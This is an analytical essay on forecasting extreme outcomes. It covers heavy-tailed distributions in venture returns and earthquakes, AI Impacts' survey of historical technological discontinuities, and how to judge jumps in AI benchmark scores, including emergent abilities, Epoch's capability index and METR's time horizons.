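Extreme outcomes can also be beneficial, as when a few inventions account for much of the value of inventive work. That value is hard to measure, so researchers often count how many later patents cite a patent. *Topology and Evolution of Technology Innovation Networks* reports that researchers agree that citation counts are skewed and include extreme values, but disagree on whether they follow a lognormal or a power law. The paper's own curve levels off for rarely cited patents and approaches a power law only at high counts. Citations are a rough proxy for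 value, and a tail exponent for citations may not hold for monetary value.

*Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) draws on several collections of start-up investments, the largest with over 27,000, and suggests that their financial returns follow a power law with α = 1.05 and a minimum return of 0.35 times the stake. Under this distribution, about two-thirds of investments lose money, but the mean return is 7.35 times the stake.

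That mean is far too high. Two-thirds of it comes from returns above 1,000 times the stake, although the highest returns in the last two decades ranged from 50 to 1,000 times. Excluding returns above 1,000 times reduces the mean to 2.4. When α is close to 1, a small sample can understate the average, but extending a fitted curve far beyond the data can badly overstate it. The paper warns that unlimited returns are unrealistic and that most losing investments return nothing, rather than 35% of the stake.

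Even with the limit of 1,000, the 3% of investments that return more than ten times the stake account for about half of all the money returned. According to *Sustainable Venture Capital* (2022), venture investors build portfolios expecting about one company in 20 to pay back the whole fund. If that rate is right and the companies succeed or fail independently, a fund with 20 companies still has a 36% chance of holding no such company. A new investor who judged the business by a few funds could easily overestimate or underestimate its returns.

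### Why earthquakes are different

Earthquakes have a tail almost as heavy as that of wars, yet seismologists can estimate how often large ones occur. They use the Gutenberg–Richter law, named after two seismologists, which gives the number N of earthquakes of at least magnitude M in a region over some period:

$$\log_{10} N = a - bM$$

The constant a depends on how active the region is. Across wide regions, b is generally slightly below 1, according to *A Prospect of Earthquake Prediction Research* (2013). If b is exactly 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. A region with 1,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more should then have ten a year of magnitude 6 or more, and one of magnitude 7 or more.

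An earthquake one magnitude higher also releases about 32 times (10^1.5) as much energy, so the energy released follows a power law with α = b/1.5, or about 0.67. A forecaster who averaged the energy of the last 20 earthquakes would do very badly.

Seismologists have thousands of small earthquakes to count, and the Gutenberg-Richter law links the frequency of small earthquakes to that of large ones. According to *No Significant Effect of Coulomb Stress on the Gutenberg-Richter Law* (2018), hazard forecasters usually estimate the overall rate of earthquakes first, then apply the law to get the chance of each magnitude. In *Calendar Time Local Earthquake Forecasts from Earthquake Nowcasts*, Rundle, Baughman and colleagues (2025) did something similar for a circle of 125 kilometres around Los Angeles. They counted the small earthquakes since the magnitude 6.7 Northridge earthquake of 1994 and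 used that count, with data from larger surrounding regions, to estimate the chance of another large earthquake within one year or five years.

In wars and IT projects, the many small cases are much less useful for estimating the large ones, because the power law starts only at about 7,000 battle deaths for wars and at twice the estimated cost for IT projects.

The method still depends on choosing the right reference class. Values of b are high along mid-ocean ridges and low where one plate slides under another. If b were 0.9 in the example above, the region would have two earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more a year instead of one. A follow-up to the Los Angeles work, *Exceedance Probabilities for Large Earthquakes From DIY Local Earthquake Ensemble Nowcasting* (2026), says the approach suits regions with several faults and is generally less appropriate for a single fault, which may normally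 be quiet.

Even with a good estimate of how often large earthquakes occur, forecasters cannot tell when the next one will come. The estimate is enough for an engineer deciding how strong to make a bridge, but not for someone deciding when to evacuate a city. Small earthquakes sometimes become more frequent before a large one, but *Increased earthquake rate prior to mainshocks* (2023) notes that researchers have not always found such an increase, which limits its use for forecasting.

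### When reference-class forecasting understates extremes

Across these fields, a forecast from past cases tends to understate the extremes under four conditions:

- The forecaster uses an average or a median in place of the whole distribution. For the 4,677 IT projects, the median overrun was zero, so a manager who relied on it would have set aside no reserve at all.
- There are few cases. With 19 Olympic Games or 72 epidemics, the largest case strongly affects the average, and a forecaster can't tell a lognormal from a power law.
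- The record is short, or the worst cases are missing from it. Marani and colleagues say that earlier researchers had missed how likely extreme epidemics are because their records were short and their methods assumed a constant process. The IT data leave out cancelled projects, and only 29 of the 367 firms that the researchers approached agreed to take part. Firms with embarrassing overruns were presumably less willing to do so.
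- Failures are linked. Independent errors partly cancel when added together, but if one failure causes others, they accumulate.

Wars provide the best evidence on linked failures. Clauset, Walter and colleagues compared battle deaths from one year to the next in conflicts between 1946 and 2008. Deaths sometimes rose tenfold or a hundredfold in a year, about as often as they fell by the same factor. A few rises in a row can turn a small war into an enormous one. Simulated wars without such escalation did not grow as large as the real ones, and differences in duration accounted for only about 15% of the variation in size. Very large civil wars tended to become less intense, but the researchers found no such tendency in wars between states.

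The evidence for IT projects is weaker. Flyvbjerg and colleagues simulated a system of 300 components in which a cost overrun in one component spread to the components connected to it. The total costs had a heavy tail, but the simulation allowed the first component to overrun by as much as 280 times its cost, so large totals were possible from the start. The power law fitted to the simulated costs also began at 29 times the budget, compared with twice the budget in the real data.

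Reference-class forecasting is much more likely to predict extremes well when the forecaster uses the whole distribution and asks about a size that past cases have reached fairly often. The 19 Olympic Games are enough to show that a 9.1% contingency is far too small, but too few to establish the expected overrun. The method also works when a stable law connects plentiful small cases to rare large ones, as with earthquakes, or when something limits how bad a case can get. In all these situations, the process must stay roughly the same, or the forecaster must have a good estimate of how its rate is changing.

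## How often technologies have jumped

Extrapolating a technological trend means assuming that it won't break, so it would help to know how often trends have broken before. AI Impacts looked for breaks in 38 trends, from building heights to chess program ratings. Large jumps were rare, but they accounted for a sizeable share of the progress.

### Converting a jump into years

The researchers started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have leapt ahead. As AI Impacts (2019) explains in an account of its methods, many came from questions on Facebook and Quora or from a bounty for good examples, and some from searching Google for pictures of abrupt graphs. For each technology the researchers chose something measurable, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected the record values. They then compared each new record with the trend before it.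 For a linear trend,

$$\text{jump} = \frac{\text{new record} - \text{old record}}{\text{yearly progress}} - \text{years since the old record}$$

This calculation gives 95 years for the earlier example, a rise from 600 to 800 units. The last term excludes catch-up progress, so if a record doesn't change for a century and then rises by the full expected amount at once, the jump is zero.

Yearly progress is the average rate between the first and last records of the current trend, calculated with logarithms if the trend is exponential. Researchers used their judgement to decide where a trend began and whether it was linear or exponential.

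Explosives are an example of an exponential trend. AI Impacts rated each explosive by its power relative to the same weight of TNT. Gunpowder, which it dates to about 800 AD, rates 0.5, and the best explosive of 1942 rates 1.85. The logarithm of the record therefore rose by ln(1.85/0.5)/1,142, or about 0.00115 a year. The Fat Man atomic bomb of 1945 rates about 4,500, so the jump was

$$\frac{\ln(4500/1.85)}{0.00115} - 3 \approx 6{,}800 \text{ years}$$

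AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rounds this to 7,000 years, and still gets more than 3,000 years if it leaves out gunpowder. A straight line through the same two points would give 3.8 million years. The bomb was an enormous jump on any of these curves, but the exact number of years means little because it depends so much on the curve.

AI Impacts calls a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. The Eiffel Tower was roughly 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the height of the tallest structure, but AI Impacts didn't count it as robust because there was hardly any trend to depart from. Nobody before 1889 had built anything more than 20% taller than the tallest pyramid (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

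### Ten events

Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one large jump (100 years or more). There were 88 jumps in all, 39 of them large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14, since a single event can cause jumps in several trends.

| Event | What it set a record for | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 |
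| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | 132 |
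| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | 6,800 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

Jumps of all kinds were most common in what AI Impacts calls product features, which are good to have but aren't the main point of the product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had a large jump.

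### Whether the jumps have a heavy tail

On average, large robust jumps made up 1.4% of the new data points in a trend but 14% of its total progress. This looks like a heavy-tailed distribution. Under a power law with α of about 1.85, the top 1.4% of cases would also supply 14% of the total.

But a lognormal would fit equally well if the standard deviation of its logarithm were about 1.1. Even under a thin-tailed exponential distribution, the top 1.4% of cases supply 7% of the total. The observed share is only twice that, which is weak evidence given that the researchers were looking for jumps.

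Twenty-six of the 38 trends had no large robust jump, and in the other 12, such jumps supplied 38% of the progress. A forecaster who applied the 14% average to a single trend would therefore probably overestimate or underestimate how much of its progress came from large jumps.

The sizes in the table look much more extreme. Applying the Hill estimator to the ten jumps, with 100 years as the minimum, gives an α of about 0.5, similar to the estimate for wars. Ten cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the units are a more basic problem. A jump in years is the size of the step divided by the earlier rate of progress, so a very slow trend can turn a moderate step into thousands of years. The Pyramid of Djoser was nearly five times as tall as anything before it, but its jump comes to 8,500 years largely because builders had taken thousands of years to get from five metres to 13.

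A better test would fit a distribution to all the steps within each trend, including the small ones. Grace listed this among the questions the project had left open.

### How the measure and the curve affect the result

The atomic bomb was far more powerful per kilogram than earlier explosives, but not clearly more powerful per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, compared with about $10,500 for a ton of TNT in 1920 (both in 2014 dollars). The comparison is rough, partly because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for small improvements in them. That would also fit how few jumps there have been in products' main measures of performance.

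The size of the telegraph's jump depends on the length of the message. Before 1858, a message from New York to London went by ship and took over a week. The first cable took about 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship, and there would have been no jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* finds a jump of 2,085 years for a message of 140 characters, a length it describes as somewhat arbitrary.

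AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) used a broader measure, multiplying the rate at which a system carries information by the distance covered. It found no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1840 and 2015. AI Impacts has since found errors in that analysis but thinks the conclusion probably holds.

Some jumps appear because a technology has to pass a threshold before it can compete for the record. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic non-stop until one had a range of about 1,600 miles. In 1919 a modified bomber made the crossing at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so 16 years of gradual gains in aircraft speed showed up all at once in the record for the fastest crossing. Ballistic missiles caused a similar jump in 1957. A missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic,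 so the first one with enough range was certain to beat every aeroplane. Grace argues that someone who followed rockets separately could plausibly have predicted that jump.

The choice of curve matters most for warships. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) tracked the largest ships of the Royal Navy between 1637 and 1876. With a linear trend followed by an exponential one, their tonnage (a measure of cargo capacity) jumped 11 times by between ten and 100 years, and their weight jumped six times. With a hyperbola, neither jumped by more than ten years. The hyperbola for tonnage was

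$$\text{tonnage} = \left(\frac{1}{c \times \text{year} + d}\right)^{1/3}$$

where c and d are constants chosen to fit the data. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero in about 1869, when the predicted tonnage becomes infinite. A ship launched in 1860 could therefore be no more than nine years ahead of the curve, however large it was. The *Great Eastern*, a civilian ship that AI Impacts compared with the navy's trend, goes from 416 years ahead on the exponential to 11 on the hyperbola. Using length instead of tonnage also shrinks the jump, to about 40 years according to *Discontinuous Progress*.

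The hyperbola describes the earlier growth reasonably well. The *Queen* of 1839, for instance, was 41 years ahead of the exponential, but AI Impacts found no dramatically new technology behind it. But the hyperbola would have been a terrible forecast. It removes the jumps near 1869 only by predicting ships of unlimited size, and by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. The *Warrior* of 1860, one of the first two armour-plated warships with iron hulls, was 77 years ahead of the exponential, and the change from wood to iron seems to explain that better than a curve chosen afterwards.

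Neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a jump of ten years. The largest jump in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* was four years, in 2008, when the organisation that rated the programs introduced faster computers and a much stronger program at the same time. Because the ratings cover 34 years, the lack of a larger jump is good evidence of smooth progress.

The evidence on image recognition is much weaker. The annual ImageNet competition, in which programs label pictures, began in 2010. Every team mislabelled at least 25% of the pictures in the first two years. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet mislabelled only 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that this jump equalled three years of progress at the earlier rate using the error rate, four using its logarithm and six using its reciprocal. With only two earlier years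 of data, nobody could know which scale was right. A ten-year jump in the plain error rate was also practically impossible, because it would have required a program that made almost no mistakes. Both trends end before the language models of the 2020s.

### Jumps and changes in the rate of progress

After a jump, a forecaster needs to know whether faster progress will follow. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply. In 14 of them, at least one such change coincided with a jump.

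*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT in 1945 and 5 million times as powerful by 1960. That is growth of about 60% a year, compared with about 0.1% a year before the war. The record for the tallest structure also jumped, from 13 metres to 146.5, as five pyramids broke it in about a century. Nobody then built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

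Grace describes the link between jumps and changes in a trend's rate of progress as a quick observation that needs checking. Of the 20 trends with jumps, 14 had at least one jump that coincided with a change of rate. Jumps may be a weaker warning of such changes than that suggests, because the 20 trends contained 88 jumps. If only one jump in each of the 14 trends coincided with a change, the share of jumps that did so would be just 16%. The researchers also decided when a new trend had begun, and a jump is an obvious place to start one.

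### A broader sample of technologies

AI Impacts found a large robust jump in 32% of the trends it studied. It chose technologies and measures that seemed likely to have jumped, so a random sample would probably contain a smaller share. For this reason, it describes its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. The bound is loose partly because the researchers examined some trends over only short periods and could have missed jumps outside them.

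A follow-up on the forum LessWrong tried to reduce this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. The author read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. Nineteen technologies seemed to have had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. The author called 12 of the discontinuities big (24% of the sample), including those in aviation, printing, aluminium and radar.

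Those judgements were much less strict than AI Impacts' measurements. The follow-up rated the transistor as a possible big discontinuity because of a new type invented in 1959, but readers objected that the new type was at first slower and less reliable, and that calculations per dollar kept growing at almost the same rate. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already studied eight of the 50 technologies. The follow-up had rated seven of them as plausible big discontinuities, but AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in only three. If the same proportion held for all 12 technologies the follow-up rated this way, about five of the 50, or 10%, would have had such a jump; the follow-up's author had independently guessed four.

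Ten per cent seems a more reasonable starting estimate than 32%, although it depends on a handful of cases. It is the chance of a jump at some point in a technology's history, so the chance of one at a particular stage, such as when a machine first matches a human expert, would be lower unless there were some special reason to expect it then.

### Algorithms

Algorithms provide a much larger sample. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. The algorithms in a family all solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. Computer hardware improved smoothly over the decades they studied, whereas algorithms made "large, but infrequent improvements". After its first algorithm, the average family improved only 1.44 times.

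One problem is to find the run of neighbouring numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first solution, in 1977, took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Researchers reduced this to n² and then n log n within two years, and to n in 1982. For a list of a million numbers, the first improvement cut the work by a factor of a million, the second by a further factor of about 50,000 and the third by about 20. No large improvement was possible after that, because any method has to read the whole list.

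Progress also varied greatly between algorithm families. Just under half had little or no improvement, while 14% improved by an average of more than 1,000% a year. In those, the number of steps in the original algorithm typically grew exponentially with the size of the problem, and a later algorithm avoided this.

As with the telegraph, the size of a jump depends on the task. One family of algorithms, which searches for the nearest match to an item, improved about 15-fold in total for 100 items and 4 million-fold for 100 million. Across all the families, 18% improved faster than hardware on problems of size 1,000, and 43% did on problems of size one billion.

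These results partly follow from the method. Sherry and Thompson counted an improvement only if it changed how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Making an algorithm 5% faster every year would not count, so their data could show progress only as a series of jumps. A few of the jumps also had no practical effect. The fastest known methods for multiplying matrices, for example, have such large fixed overhead that Sherry and Thompson knew of nobody who had used them. In the algorithm families for which they could reconstruct the full number of steps, about 65% of the total, however, they found that such overhead had generally not grown.

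Still, the data show that a measure can stay flat for years and then improve a millionfold. On average, 1.55% of the algorithm families that took about n³ steps improved to n² each year. This is rare for any one family, but someone who relied on 50 of these families would see about three such improvements every four years.

### Too rare to plan for, or too large to ignore

The historical record gives some support to forecasters who ignore jumps. The trends AI Impacts studied averaged 0.001 large robust jumps a year each, or about a 1% chance per decade, and that rate is probably too high because of how the trends were chosen. A forecaster who wants a best guess for a single trend can reasonably extrapolate it. If jumps account for 14% of all progress, allowing for them raises expected progress by about 16% (1/0.86), which is often less than the uncertainty about the trend.

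Ignoring jumps makes much less sense for someone who would be seriously harmed by one or who has to watch many technologies. If 100 independent trends each have a 1% chance of a large jump in a decade, the chance of at least one is 63%. Planning for a typical jump wouldn't be enough either. The ten jumps in the table have a median size of 450 years and a mean of about 2,050, and the Pyramid of Djoser and nuclear weapons account for three-quarters of the total.

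The bigger difficulty is deciding whether to use the rate per year or the rate per record. Some of AI Impacts' trends go back thousands of years with very few records, which lowers the number of jumps per year. Google DeepMind has since used the investigation as a base rate for AI, where records are broken much more often. If a field sets a new record every month and 1.4% of new records are large robust jumps, the chance of at least one such jump in a year is 16%, compared with 0.1% using the per-year rate. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because records that are broken every month tend to be broken by small amounts, but the two estimates differ by a factor of more than 100.

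## When a rise in AI test scores is a jump

A forecaster has to define a jump in AI capability before counting jumps, and whether a rise in test scores qualifies depends on the scale. In March 2026, frontier models scored under 1% on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. Equal increases in the percentage of a test completed can represent very different amounts of progress, so the size of this rise is not enough to establish that it was a jump.

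### Percentages and log-odds

A percentage can't go below 0 or above 100, so it can't follow a straight line for long. Suppose a test has a few easy questions, many of medium difficulty and a few hard ones. A weak AI system solves almost nothing, and a small improvement hardly changes its score. The score climbs quickly once the system can handle the medium questions, then more slowly when only the hardest remain. The score therefore follows an S-curve over time even if the system's ability grows at a constant rate.

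Converting the score to log-odds straightens the curve:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Here p is the share of the test solved. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 2% has −3.89 and 4% has −3.18. Going from 2% to 4% therefore adds 0.71, while going from 50% to 52% adds only 0.08. Both steps are two percentage points, but on this scale the first is about nine times as large. Going from 96% to 98% also adds 0.71, because it halves the failures.

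Log-odds work well only if scores follow this kind of S-curve from 0% to 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing alone gives about 25%, and mistakes in a test's answer key may keep the highest possible score below 100%. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects more broadly that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as with degrees Celsius. Without such a scale, you can't say how big an improvement was. That seems right, strictly speaking, but a forecaster can still check whether a jump shows up on several reasonable scales, and should be suspicious if it shows up on only one.

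### All-or-nothing tasks

Some tasks require every step to be right. If a system gets each step right with probability r, and errors are independent, it completes n steps with probability rⁿ. On a 100-step task, raising reliability per step from 95% to 99% raises the success rate from 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰) to 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰), an increase of about 60 times.

Now suppose the error rate halves every year:

| Year | Errors per step | Success on 100 steps |
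|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 8% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 28% |
| 4 | 0.625% | 53% |

Someone who tested only the whole task would see almost no progress for two years and then a sudden new ability. Converting scores to log-odds reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 99% adds 1.7 to the log-odds of completing a single step, but 4.6 to the log-odds of completing the whole task.

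The length of task that the system can complete is a better measure here. With an error rate of e per step, the system has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/e steps, which is 14 steps at 95% reliability per step and 69 at 99%. Each halving of the error rate doubles that length, so steady progress doesn't look like a jump. Real systems can sometimes correct their own mistakes, in which case they will do better than this calculation suggests.

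### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small language models lacked and larger ones acquired abruptly. If new abilities appear this way, extrapolating from smaller models won't predict them. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these breakthroughs were artifacts of the chosen metric. Researchers had often counted an answer only if it exactly matched the right one, which creates the same threshold effect as the 100-step task. When the metric gave partial credit for close answers, most of the sudden rises became smooth. But about 8% of the datasets with the sharpest breakthroughs in one large collection still showed sudden rises.

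Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) disagreed with both sides in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they can't tell what another run would have done. At each size, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

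At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result changed from failure to success between two neighbouring sizes. Anyone who trained only one model of each size would probably have reported a sudden breakthrough. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure of error, so the metric could not fully explain it.

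They found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its final layers and retraining it 80 times with different random seeds. They tested it on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the retraining data, nearly every run scored about zero because the model did not answer in the required format. At 10%, some runs still scored about zero, while others matched or beat the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored about 25% or higher.

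Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when an ability appears during training. They used language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. The timing varied from seed to seed. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some smaller models never did.

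The sudden improvement coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier words it draws on. Copying the new patterns into the version saved just before the change gave that version most of the ability. This is good evidence that something inside the model had changed abruptly.

So a single ability can appear suddenly in a single model even though the chance of acquiring it rises smoothly with size. Which model it appears in is partly luck. These models are all tiny by current standards, and nobody can afford to train hundreds of copies of a frontier model to check whether the same is true at that scale. If it is, a measure that combines many abilities should be much smoother than a measure of any one of them, because lucky and unlucky draws partly cancel.

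### Epoch's capability index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built an index of this kind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Few models had taken all the same tests, but there was enough overlap to estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. They assumed that

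$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)$$

where p is the score of model m on test b, C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty. (This α is unrelated to the tail exponent.) It describes how steeply scores on the test rise with capability. A test whose questions are all about equally hard has a high α, since a model that can solve one can soon solve most of them. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1.

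On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 2.65. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). On a test as steep as WinoGrande, a year of progress at that rate would raise a model's score from 50% to 63%, but a model that started at 2% would reach only 3.4%.

The index describes each model with one number, which is only roughly accurate. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, tended to do better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one involving images. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the index by late 2026 (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Epoch gave these two and four other models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

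### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a system completes half the time. The two hours in a two-hour time horizon are the person's working time, and the system is usually several times faster.

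METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate if there are no reliable times.
2. An AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-curve that relates the system's chance of success to the logarithm of task length, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

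A model that solves about half of two-hour tasks usually has a much better chance on some of them than on others. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it had an even chance of solving tasks that take people that long. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
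|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

The GPT-4 figure comes from Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and the figures for the two Claude models come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR published its latest measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these measurements put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

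The longest time horizons are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had expanded its collection to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31. By May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but most of their human times are also estimates. METR (2026) also tentatively suggested that errors in the human times might bias the best models' time horizons upward, and that correcting for this could lower them by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

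An error that affects every model equally does little harm when we measure jumps. If every time horizon is twice as long as it should be, the ratio between any two is still right. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A plausible systematic error could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

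A worse problem is that equal ratios may not mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and compared this with how long it took people. Among tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also calculated a direct score of each system's ability, which doesn't rely on human times in the same way. After rescaling, this score almost exactly matched METR's published trend. METR assumed that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, and this assumption seems to have accidentally made its time horizons a fairly good measure of ability.

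Test scores may also improve faster than performance at real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons inferred from Epoch's index with data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the size of a jump, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the test trend implied. This is only four months of data from one company, but if the difference in growth persists, a jump on METR's tasks could mean a much smaller improvement at real work.

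### How large recent steps have been

AI Impacts' measure of a jump, in years of earlier progress, also works on these scales. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5 and raised the time horizon from about five hours to 12, which is 1.26 doublings. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months,

$$\text{jump} = 1.26 \times 7 - 2.5 \approx 6 \text{ months}$$

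If we use the ends of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 instead of the central estimate, the model is somewhere between two months behind the trend and two years ahead of it. Even two years is far below the ten that AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump.

This reflects the choice of unit as much as it reflects AI. Ten years of progress at one doubling every seven months would multiply the time horizon by about 145,000. Starting from five hours, a jump that large would produce a model able to do tasks that take a person about 360 years of full-time work. On Epoch's index, ten years of progress is 5.5 units, more than five times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Measuring in years of past progress made the Pyramid of Djoser's jump look enormous, but when progress is already fast, almost nothing can count as a jump on that measure. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows tenfold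 in a year without any jump. For planning, the size of the step on the original scale probably matters more than its size in years.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

The evidence for a trend change is stronger than the evidence for a jump. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to Epoch's index and found that the best fit had them meeting in April 2024. The slope rose there from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, which is just below the factor of two they had chosen as their threshold for detecting an acceleration.

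By itself, the break in the index is weak evidence of an acceleration. In tests on artificial data, the method usually detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the cases with no acceleration. If a forecaster thinks beforehand that an acceleration is 10% likely, an alarm should raise that to only 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.38), or 23%, even if the method detects every real acceleration.

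METR's data support the same conclusion. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months (210 days) since 2019, with signs of a faster rate in 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August, and saw no very large jumps. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that by October 2026, METR's estimate for the period after 2023 was 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days, well below the long-run figure of 210.

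Both measures cover many of the same models, and Epoch's index predicts METR's time horizons fairly well, so they don't confirm the change independently. METR also notes that its trend depends somewhat on its choice of tasks. Still, the faster rate has lasted for over two years, which is much better evidence than the original break. The doubling time has also kept falling, to 3.6 months (about 110 days) in METR's latest update, which looks more like a continuing acceleration than a single change in 2024.

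There may have been another increase since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Mowshowitz reports this estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

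### The rival S-curve

Exponential growth and the early part of an S-curve look almost the same, so the same data can support opposite forecasts. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. They concluded that a plateau was at least plausible.

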